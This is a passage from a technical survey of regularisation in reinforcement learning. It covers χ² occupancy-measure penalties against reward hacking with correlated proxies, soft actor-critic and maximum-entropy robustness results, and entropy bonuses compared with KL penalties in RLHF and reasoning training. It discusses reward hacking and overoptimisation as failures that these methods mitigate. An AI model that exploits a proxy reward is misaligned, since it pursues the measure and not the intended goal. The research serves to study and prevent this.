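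Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the χ² divergence between the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. In the example, the divergence is about 24.

Their theory starts from a definition of a reasonable proxy: its correlation with the true reward, written $c$ here, is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The proxy then equals $c$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this error gives

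$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac1c\left(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In the four-answer example, the correlation is 0.78, so the proxy looks good. The policy that always answers D improves the proxy by 3.5 standard deviations, but the lower bound on its true improvement is −3.4, and the actual change is −3.0. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a general bound of this kind.

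Occupancy measures can't be computed exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. They tested the method on simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds (higher is better), with the best penalty strength for each method.

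| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

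For insulin, almost all of the gain came from penalising visits instead of actions. Policies with similar doses at each step left patients with very different glucose levels, because the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. For the tomatoes, using χ² mattered more than switching to visits.

On traffic, a χ² penalty on visited states alone scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe the advantage of penalising visits as consistent. KL on visited states gave the best result on the pandemic task, −10.24. The comparison also assumes that developers can find the best penalty strength, which they can't do reliably without access to the true reward. However, visit penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

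For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, penalising visits is equivalent to penalising actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, χ² scored 16.94, KL 16.81, the reference policy 16.37, and training with no penalty 9.16. The difference between χ² and KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and visits to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

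Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by training against the worst reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy. With the rewards scaled as before, the policy maximises

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy}]-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy}]^2}.$$

The subtraction inside the root removes the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy, because the known correlation already limits the error in that direction. For the policy that always answers D, the new bound is −3.0, the true value.

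Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments. This is partly expected, because their method trains for the worst case directly, but they also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations. Both methods need a value for $c$, which developers can measure only by scoring some of the reference policy's behaviour with the true reward. Even a correct value does not limit the error in states that the reference policy never visits.

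## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

An entropy bonus needs no reference policy, no fixed dataset and no estimate of how closely the proxy follows the true reward. It simply pays the policy for being random. For a single decision, this has the same optimum as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. Over a sequence of decisions, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],$$

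which includes a bonus for the randomness of its later choices. A state can therefore be attractive because it leaves many acceptable options open, even if a better option exists elsewhere.

### The soft Bellman equations

The proof for the KL target carries over to each state, with the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ in place of the reward and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. For any policy,

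$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s,a)]+\alpha H(\pi)=V(s)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where the best policy $\pi^*$ and the soft value $V$ that it achieves are

$$\pi^*(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha},\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

With $n$ actions, $V$ is at least the largest $Q$ and exceeds it by at most $\alpha\log n$. It reaches this upper limit when all actions have the same $Q$.

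*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out that $Q(s,a)$ includes the entropy bonuses for all later choices but not the bonus for the current one. The algorithm adds the current bonus only when it updates the policy.

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) proves that applying these equations repeatedly converges to the right values. With continuous actions, however, the sum becomes an integral that an algorithm generally can't compute exactly, and sampling from $e^{Q/\alpha}$ is also intractable.

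*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) avoids the integral by alternating between two steps. The first evaluates the current policy, using $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)]$. The second picks, from a family of manageable policies, the one with the smallest reverse KL from the policy proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. By the identity above, the new policy's $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]+\alpha H(\pi)$ is at least as high as the old one's in every state, and any gains also raise the values of earlier states that lead there. For finite action sets, the paper proves that the procedure converges to the best policy in the family.

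### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates these two steps with neural networks. The agent stores each transition in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, including transitions from older versions of the policy.

Two networks, the twin critics, estimate $Q$. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm samples an action $a'$ from the current policy and trains both critics towards

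$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big).$$

The bars mark slow-moving copies of the critics, which keep the target from shifting too quickly. Using the lower estimate counteracts overestimation, though less effectively when both critics make the same errors, a weakness shared by ensembles of reward models. Taking the lower estimate failed on the fixed hopper data, but SAC keeps collecting new data that can correct an overrated action.

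The policy network, or actor, outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over actions. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-Q(s,a)\big],$$

which equals α times the reverse KL from the second step, apart from a constant. Implementations differ in which estimate they use for $Q$ here. The pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, averages the critics.

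Haarnoja and colleagues say one advantage of the objective is that the policy gives equal probability to equally attractive actions. That is true of the exact optimum, but SAC's actor uses a normal distribution, which has only one peak. If two equally good actions lie far apart, covering both would put much of the probability on the poor actions in between. Reverse KL penalises the actor only slightly for dropping one of them, so it tends to choose one. SAC can still produce varied behaviour, because small random choices at each step can add up to different routes.

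The remaining setting is the temperature. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by 10, so a temperature that suits one task may ruin another. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore let the user choose a target entropy $\bar H$, and the algorithm adjusts α to reach it by minimising

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log\pi(a|s)+\bar H)\big].$$

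The slope of this loss is the policy's average entropy minus the target, so α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random.

For actions with $m$ components, the usual target entropy is $-m$, since the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), for example, used −18 for an underwater vehicle whose actions have 18 components. A normal distribution has an entropy of −1 when its standard deviation is about 0.09, which is modest noise for an action that ranges from −1 to 1.

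Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic adjustment largely removed the need to tune SAC for each task. But the rule sets the entropy target from the number of action components alone, regardless of how much precision the task requires. The target applies to the average over visited states, so a policy can still be precise in some states if it is more random in others.

### Evidence on exploration

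Researchers credit the entropy bonus with better exploration, smoother optimisation and greater robustness.

The entropy bonus is supposed to help exploration by stopping a policy from settling on the first thing that works. Wang and colleagues tested this by training simulated robots with four versions of PPO that differed in how they counted entropy. The table gives average returns over five random seeds.

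| Entropy bonus | Four-legged robot | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,919 | 2,387 | 2,255 |
| Current step only | 3,888 | 2,696 | 3,292 |
| Every step | 3,846 | 3,105 | 4,994 |
| Every step, current step counted twice | 3,241 | 2,612 | −115 |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how many seeds got stuck in poor local solutions, because the best runs of the different versions were often close. The bonus made no difference for the four-legged robot, and counting one step twice was disastrous for the half-cheetah, so the benefit depends heavily on the task and the implementation. The version with a bonus only for the current step also used a different coefficient, so it is harder to compare with the others.

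*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example of this mechanism. An agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. It earned reward for moving closer, lost 200 for hitting the wall, and gained 500 for reaching the goal. The agent trained with PPO without an entropy bonus moved up to the wall, and its action distribution then narrowed until it no longer tried going around. The SAC agent went around and scored 502. SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, but the narrowing distribution is what the exploration argument predicts.

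### Evidence on smoother optimisation

An entropy bonus might also make training easier by reshaping the objective, even if the agent has nothing left to discover. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) tested this on a small grid with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. Ordinary policy optimisation still got poor results, and adding entropy led to better solutions. In larger environments, visualisations showed that more random policies could make the objective smoother, although the effect varied among them.

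An entropy bonus may speed up learning by helping to keep the policy away from regions where the gradient is small. If a softmax policy chooses between two actions and gives the better one probability $p$, the gradient of expected reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p=0.01$. Even with perfect information, a policy that has nearly eliminated the better action therefore learns about 25 times more slowly than one that gives both actions equal probability.

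### What the robustness theorem covers

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the maximum-entropy objective gives a lower bound on a policy's worst-case performance. They treat changes to the reward and to the environment's dynamics separately.

For rewards, set α = 1 and let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the amount by which an adversary lowers the reward. The adversary sees the policy first and must keep within a budget ε:

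$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The worst-case return is then $J(\pi)-\varepsilon$. This is the dual form of the penalty again, with a uniform reference policy. The budget applies on average, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

Eysenbach and Levine's statement of the theorem omits the $-\varepsilon$, which inflates the guarantee, just as leaving out the constant $\alpha\log n$ did in the four-answer example. If two actions have rewards 2 and 1, the maximum of the objective is 2.31. But the guarantee covers even the unchanged reward only if the budget $\varepsilon$ is at least $\log 2$, so the guaranteed value is at most 1.62.

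In an appendix, they conclude that a higher temperature covers fewer reward functions. The set they analyse there has a budget of zero, so it contains only rewards that are higher than the training reward for every action. Brekelmans and colleagues trace odd results of this kind to the missing constant.

The result for dynamics requires positive rewards, and transitions with finite entropy. The policy must also train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

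$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H(s'|s,a),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. An adversary may replace the transition probabilities $p$ with $\tilde p$, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

With the budget included, the bound is

$$\log\big(\text{worst-case return}\big)\ge J(\pi;\,p,\bar r)+\log T-\varepsilon.$$

The published bound omits the budget ε here too, and it fails in simple cases. If every reward is 1 and a policy chooses at random between two actions, each leading to either of two equally likely states, the bound implies a one-step return of 4. Even leaving the dynamics unchanged requires ε to be $\log 4$, and subtracting this from the logarithm of the bound gives the correct return of 1.

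The logarithm makes the training reward pessimistic. Apart from the entropy and budget terms, the bound depends on the geometric mean of the rewards, so one step with a very low reward lowers it sharply. Two steps with rewards of 1 and 0.01 count as 0.2 in total instead of 1.01.

The constraint rules out dynamics in which transitions that were common in training become very rare. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, where the next state is normally distributed, the theorem covers an adversary that shifts the average and increases the spread, but the divergence is infinite if the average shifts and the spread stays the same. This is a serious limitation, because a heavier load or a worn motor can change what a robot's actions do without adding noise. The theorem also doesn't cover deterministic simulators with continuous states, because their transitions don't have finite entropy.

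### What the robustness experiments found

The experiments suggest that maximum-entropy policies are robust in more situations than the theorem covers. Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle on the usual path. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC policy had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle.

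In another test, they moved the puck 20 steps into the episode. Policies trained at every temperature did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained at the highest temperature succeeded when the puck moved far. They also trained policies to insert a peg into a hole and searched for the worst change in the hole's position. Both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time when the changes were small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

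Adding noise to an ordinary policy is not an adequate substitute for maximum-entropy training. On a navigation task with penalised regions, the maximum-entropy policy moved precisely near those regions and more randomly after passing them. An ordinary policy with constant added noise could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalised regions.

The evidence for robustness to reward errors is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine evaluated policies on the worst-case reward $r-\log\pi$, and only the maximum-entropy policies did well. But the average of this reward is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, so the test mostly measures what those policies were trained to maximise.

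When Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots, SAC with a high temperature did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. They don't claim that it is the best robust method available. Users must still choose a temperature, the set of disturbances covered is hard to interpret, and the policies may not be robust to more standard sets, such as those defined by a KL limit.

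### When the bonus favours the wrong state

Suppose an agent has to choose between states X and Y, each with ten actions. In X, one action is worth 1 and nine are worth 0. In Y, all ten are worth 0.6. The best plan is to enter X and take the good action. The soft values are

$$V(X)=\alpha\log\big(e^{1/\alpha}+9\big),\qquad V(Y)=0.6+\alpha\log 10.$$

| α | Soft value of X | Soft value of Y | Average reward in X | Average reward in Y |
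|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At α = 0.5, the agent prefers Y. This is partly sensible because a policy this random would take the good action in X only 45% of the time. At α = 0.3, the preference is harder to defend, because the policy would earn more in X but the agent still prefers Y for its larger entropy bonus. The agent prefers X only when α falls below about 0.18. Measuring randomness by KL from the uniform policy would not change these preferences, because it subtracts $\alpha\log 10$ from both values.

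The maximum-entropy policy maximises the sum of return and entropy bonus, so its return can fall short of the best possible return by at most the bonus it collects. With $n$ actions, that bonus is at most $\alpha\log n/(1-\gamma)$. For ten actions, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 23, so the guarantee may be weak in a long task.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a case with continuous actions and α = 1. From the first state, half the action range leads to a good state and the other half to a bad one. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The discounted soft values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one.

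An exact maximum-entropy policy would almost never miss the narrow target in the good state, so its preference for the other state comes entirely from entropy. At a temperature of 1, using the whole action range instead of a tenth of it adds $\log 10$, or 2.30, to the objective, which is more than the reward difference of 2. At any temperature below about 0.87, the policy would prefer the good state. In the experiment, SAC converged to the middle of the wrong half, whereas PPO learned to choose the correct half.

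Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in any problem with continuous actions, they can insert extra states so that the maximum-entropy policy in a chosen state follows any distribution they like, while the best ordinary policy is unaffected. Doing this throughout the problem can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy. More data or exploration would not help, because this bad policy is the optimum of the maximum-entropy objective. However, the proof tailors the extra states to the temperature, so it gives little indication of how often the failure arises in real tasks.

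### Tasks that need precise control

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six realistic simulated control tasks with five random seeds. PPO did better at steering a vehicle along a path at high speed, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better on the hopper, on the task with the wall, and on swinging up and balancing a two-link arm. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor, but always failed when the policy had to control all four rotors separately.

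The vehicle and the quadrotor are sometimes in states where only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. After a mistake, all the available actions may be about equally bad, so the policy can act randomly with little loss of reward and receive a large entropy bonus.

To check that entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a second pair of critics on SAC's own data, without the entropy bonus for later steps. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's soft critics favoured an action that took it further away, while the plain critics favoured braking and steering back, as PPO did. This is better evidence than the comparison between SAC and PPO because both pairs of critics learned from the same data.

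They then built a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that compares the two pairs of critics in each state and updates the policy with the plain critics when the two pairs disagree strongly. They made the same change to soft Q-learning, an earlier maximum-entropy algorithm. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 (868) | −475 (245) | 3,484 (324) |
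| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 (637) | −667 (233) | 2,572 (901) |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 (725) | −248 (45) | 3,285 (958) |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 (453) | −6,083 (1,632) | 2,998 (158) |
| Soft Q-learning, AdaEnt | −2,078 (266) | −4,499 (864) | 3,116 (25) |

SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the quadrotor's losses, and its results were much more consistent. The improvement on the vehicle is less certain because it is smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary SAC runs. SAC-AdaEnt lost little performance on the hopper and scored 501.5 on the wall task, almost the same as SAC.

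Adjusting α automatically improved results on the vehicle but worsened them on the quadrotor and the hopper. The method uses one temperature for all states, so it can't remove the entropy bonus only where precision matters.

SAC-AdaEnt keeps the entropy of the current choice in the actor's loss but removes the bonus for the entropy of later choices, which suggests that this bonus caused the failures. Yet Wang and colleagues got their best average results on the hopper and the half-cheetah when they included it. The bonus may help a hopper find a better way of moving, even though it leads a quadrotor into unrecoverable states.

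### Lowering the temperature over time

An agent could use a high temperature while it explores and a low one later. In the choice between X and Y, suppose the agent knows that every action in Y is worth 0.6 but has not yet found the good action in X, so it values every action there at 0. At α = 0.5, it enters X 23% of the time and tries each action there equally often, so it finds the good action after about 43 attempts on average. At α = 0.1, it enters X only 0.25% of the time and needs about 4,000 attempts.

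After the discovery, the low temperature is better. If the agent chooses between X and Y with the soft policy, it earns 0.55 on average at α = 0.5 and 0.94 at α = 0.1. So lowering α after the agent has found the good action works better than either fixed setting, but lowering it too early could leave the agent in Y for thousands of attempts. In a real task, the right time to lower α is unknown, because nobody knows when the agent has found all the good actions.

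*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) gives the usual reason for changing the temperature α during training, which is that the need to explore should decline. It describes automatic adjustment as a search for the lowest α that maintains a minimum entropy. With a fixed entropy target, however, α need not keep falling, and it can rise again if the policy's entropy drops below the target.

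Lowering α also makes the policy somewhat less robust, since the arm was protected against large displacements of the puck only at the highest temperature. It also makes the policy more sensitive to small errors in the critics. If two actions are equally good but the critics' estimate for one is 0.05 too high, the odds of the policy choosing that action over the other are 1.1 to 1 at α = 0.5, 1.6 to 1 at α = 0.1, and nearly 150 to 1 at α = 0.01. Learned values are rarely exactly equal, so a very low temperature brings back the loss of diversity.

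Lowering α also changes the values the critics must estimate, because those values include the entropy bonus. When α falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the soft value of Y drops from 1.75 to 0.83 even though its rewards stay the same. If α falls faster than the critics can adjust, they will continue to overestimate the value of states like Y. Reducing the bonus only in states that need precision would avoid some of these problems, but Zhang and colleagues consider their own method of finding those states unrealistic for problems with many dimensions.

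## Entropy bonuses and KL penalties tested side by side in language models

Most of the evidence for entropy bonuses comes from experiments with simulated robots. Çağatan and Akgün compared them directly with KL penalties for training language models on human preferences, and the entropy bonus did badly. Entropy bonuses have done better in reasoning training, where a program checks the answers, but mainly in heavily modified forms.

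### A direct comparison on summaries

Çağatan and Akgün trained two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used RLOO, an algorithm that needs no value network because it compares each sampled answer with the other samples for the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

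The KL runs used the standard penalised reward from RLHF. The entropy runs used

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The less likely the policy was to give an answer, the larger the bonus.

Çağatan and Akgün first trained the 1B model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well with a KL penalty, but every entropy coefficient led to overoptimisation. At $10^{-7}$, training was more stable and win rates were reasonable, but a run without the entropy bonus also reached about 50%. Good KL runs reached 50–55%, and the starting supervised model reached 30–35%. The lower learning rate therefore seems to explain most of the improvement.

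With the 2.8B model, no run with an entropy bonus beat the supervised model, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$. Runs with a KL penalty gave strong results at a learning rate 20 times as high, over the same number of steps.

The entropy bonus shrank and then stabilised in successful runs, but rose in overoptimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that entropy makes exploitation worse. The correlation is weak evidence, because a policy that drifts into strange text may become less predictable whatever caused the drift. But the bonus doesn't discourage such drift. Suppose the policy moves from fluent text, where each sampled token has a probability of 0.5, to odd text, where each has a probability of 0.01. The bonus for an answer rises from 0.69α to 4.6α. If the reference policy gives each odd token a probability of 0.0001, a KL penalty deducts 4.6β per token, or 230β for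 a 50-token summary.

Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the term, so that training penalised entropy. With the 1B model, this prevented overoptimisation and gave competitive results at $10^{-6}$, where every bonus had failed. This is better evidence than the correlation because they deliberately reversed the pressure on entropy. The penalty may have worked because lowering entropy keeps the policy on answers that the supervised model already favoured, which would make the penalty a crude substitute for a reference policy. The penalty was unreliable with the 2.8B model, where it either stalled learning or allowed overoptimisation.

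In the entropy runs, KL from the reference policy grew almost linearly. With a well-tuned KL penalty, its growth slowed sharply after an initial rise. The 1B and 2.8B entropy runs ended at almost the same KL, yet only the larger model was overoptimised, so a KL value that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Çağatan and Akgün also limited each update more tightly by reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the 2.8B model still overoptimised.

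The KL penalty had its own weakness, sensitivity to β. Çağatan and Akgün show two KL runs that differed only in β, one with a high win rate and the other overoptimised. They found that small changes in β could have large effects, and that each model needed its own β even on the same data.

The study is a preprint that tested two small models from one family on one dataset, with a language model as the judge, so it is poor evidence about how a much larger model would behave. The entropy runs also divided their bonus by the length of the answer, while the KL runs did not divide their penalty, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the anchor. Still, the result fits the theory, because an entropy bonus also did worse than no training in the four-answer example.

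### Why a similar objective works offline

Çağatan and Akgün had a good reason to expect better. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), introduced in 2024, trains on preference pairs as DPO does but has no reference policy, and it performs well. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-m\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $m$ is a margin by which the first score should exceed the second.

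They show that this loss comes from the maximum-entropy objective in the same way that DPO's comes from the KL objective. Solving the entropy target for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y|x)+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels, so the predicted chance that people prefer $y_w$ is $\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y_w|x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_l|x)\big)$. Replacing α with $\alpha/|y|$ and adding the margin gives SimPO.

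The replacement is not quite legitimate, because $Z(x)$ cancels only if both answers have the same temperature. If we instead put the length-dependent temperature into the objective from the start and solve for the optimum, the difference in rewards contains an extra term,

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right).$$

With α = 2 and answers of 30 and 60 tokens, this is only 0.03, so SimPO is very nearly a maximum-entropy method. However, the margin does not come from the entropy objective.

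Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works when the online version fails partly because it trains on a fixed dataset, so every answer in its loss came from a competent writer or model. In online training, the policy samples its own answers, and the bonus is largest for the least likely of them.

The second is that the margin stands in for a reference policy. DPO's loss subtracts

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

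from the policy's own log-ratio, in the same place where SimPO subtracts $m$. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with DPO, the average log-ratio under the reference stayed within a narrow range, so a constant might replace it. But they plotted averages over batches, which can stay steady even if individual pairs vary widely. They also note that SimPO can match DPO with a margin of zero, so the margin can't be the main explanation.

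SimPO can also overoptimise. Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with margins from 0 to 2 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO. Every run overoptimised, and larger margins made it worse. The probabilities of the answers in the dataset fell sharply in these runs, which SimPO's loss allows, as DPO's does. SimPO did much better at $2\times10^{-7}$. A fixed dataset therefore helps when there is no reference policy, but the learning rate still has to be low enough for the model and task.

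### Why a vocabulary is different from a set of motor commands

An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random. This is tolerable for the simulated robots on which soft actor-critic became well known. They have a few motors, and a slightly wider distribution mostly adds commands close to those the policy already preferred. Similar commands usually have similar effects, and the robot can often correct a small mistake on the next step.

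Tokens don't have neighbours in this sense. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard robot tasks have three to six continuous controls, while a reasoning model chooses from hundreds of thousands of tokens, thousands of times per answer. At any step, nearly all of those tokens would make no sense. If ten of 150,000 tokens would make sense, spreading the probability evenly over those ten gives an entropy of 2.3 nats, while spreading it over the whole vocabulary gives 11.9, so most of the available entropy comes from giving probability to tokens that make no sense.

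Jiang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005. Entropy had exploded by step 40. The distribution for the first token was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the answers were mostly meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided the explosion but had almost no effect on entropy.

Length makes the problem worse. *TRE* (2026) points out that if a fraction ε of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, the chance of a coherent chain of $T$ tokens scales as $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For 1,000 tokens, this chance is 90% when ε is 0.01% but only 0.004% when ε is 1%. The formula is too pessimistic because it counts any chain with an invalid token as incoherent, when a model can recover from an odd word. But Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stray token can make the model less certain about the next one, so one error may also lead to more.

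The way training code averages the terms may explain why such small coefficients matter. The common form of GRPO averages both the reward term and the entropy over the tokens in an answer. Because the answer has one reward but each token has its own entropy, training weighs the reward against α times the sum of the token entropies. For a 1,000-token answer with α = 0.005, raising every token's entropy by 1 counts for 5 points, while a correct answer counts for 1. GRPO also rescales rewards, which changes the exact ratio. Implementations that average differently need different coefficients.

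Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives a theoretical version of the vocabulary argument. For a softmax policy, the bound on the reward that the bonus can cost contains the term

$$\alpha\log\frac{\text{number of possible answers}}{\text{number of optimal answers}}.$$

One of Shen's experiments used α = 0.002 and a maximum answer length of 3,072 tokens. For answers of that length, the term would be about 31 if 1,000 of 150,000 tokens were acceptable at every step. With the same α, it would be 0.14 for a game with 100 steps and ten actions, five of them acceptable. Since the reward can't exceed 1, a bound of 31 guarantees nothing, but it also doesn't prove that the entropy bonus does harm.

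Shen's synthetic test is more informative because it varied the number of optimal actions while keeping the total at 100,000. An entropy bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but gave no benefit when five or fewer were.

### Entropy bonuses in reasoning training

Developers often leave out the entropy bonus when training language models to reason. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy soon falls to near zero without intervention, but they call the ordinary bonus ineffective. Since then, several groups have tried to make the bonus work by restricting it to plausible tokens or adjusting its weight during training.

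SIREN, a method from Jiang and colleagues, calculates entropy only over the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. It then applies the entropy term only at the positions where this entropy is highest, often at words such as "Then" that affect the direction of the argument. Finally, it replaces the usual reward for higher entropy with a penalty on the squared distance from the model's initial entropy. The penalty therefore depends slightly on the starting model, unlike an ordinary entropy bonus.

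Shen's method, AEnt, calculates entropy over only the most likely 67% or 75% of tokens and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a set range. If these percentages are shares of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, around 100,000 tokens remain and most are still nonsense, so it is hard to see why the restriction would help much. In a separate test, an adjusted coefficient gave about the same accuracy as a constant one, but it prevented a late explosion in entropy and kept answers shorter.

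Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, restrict the bonus to hard questions. Their method, AER, gives a question a larger bonus when fewer of the model's sampled answers are correct, and no bonus once accuracy passes a threshold. It also sets a target entropy, by default 40% of the initial value, and adjusts the overall coefficient in small steps, raising it when entropy is below the target and lowering it when entropy is above. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simpler rule that turns the bonus on only when entropy falls below a threshold.

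The table shows average accuracy on each study's mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. A majority vote takes the most common of 8 or 32 sampled answers.

| Study and model | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Modified bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answers | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
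| Jiang and colleagues, same model, majority vote | 48.7 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0 | 48.8 | 55.4 |

The ordinary entropy bonus added between 0.2 and 2.8 points. The smallest of these gains mean little, particularly as Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score. The modified versions added more, but some of the benchmarks are tiny. SIREN's most prominent result, a gain of 6.6 points over the best competing method on each of two AIME competitions, amounts to two more problems out of 30 on each.

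AEnt also reached GRPO's best score sooner, after 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 with the first model and 186 instead of 237 with the second. AER raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples is correct to 76.0%, compared with 66.0% for GRPO. The untrained model scored 66.6%, so GRPO alone had slightly reduced the chance.

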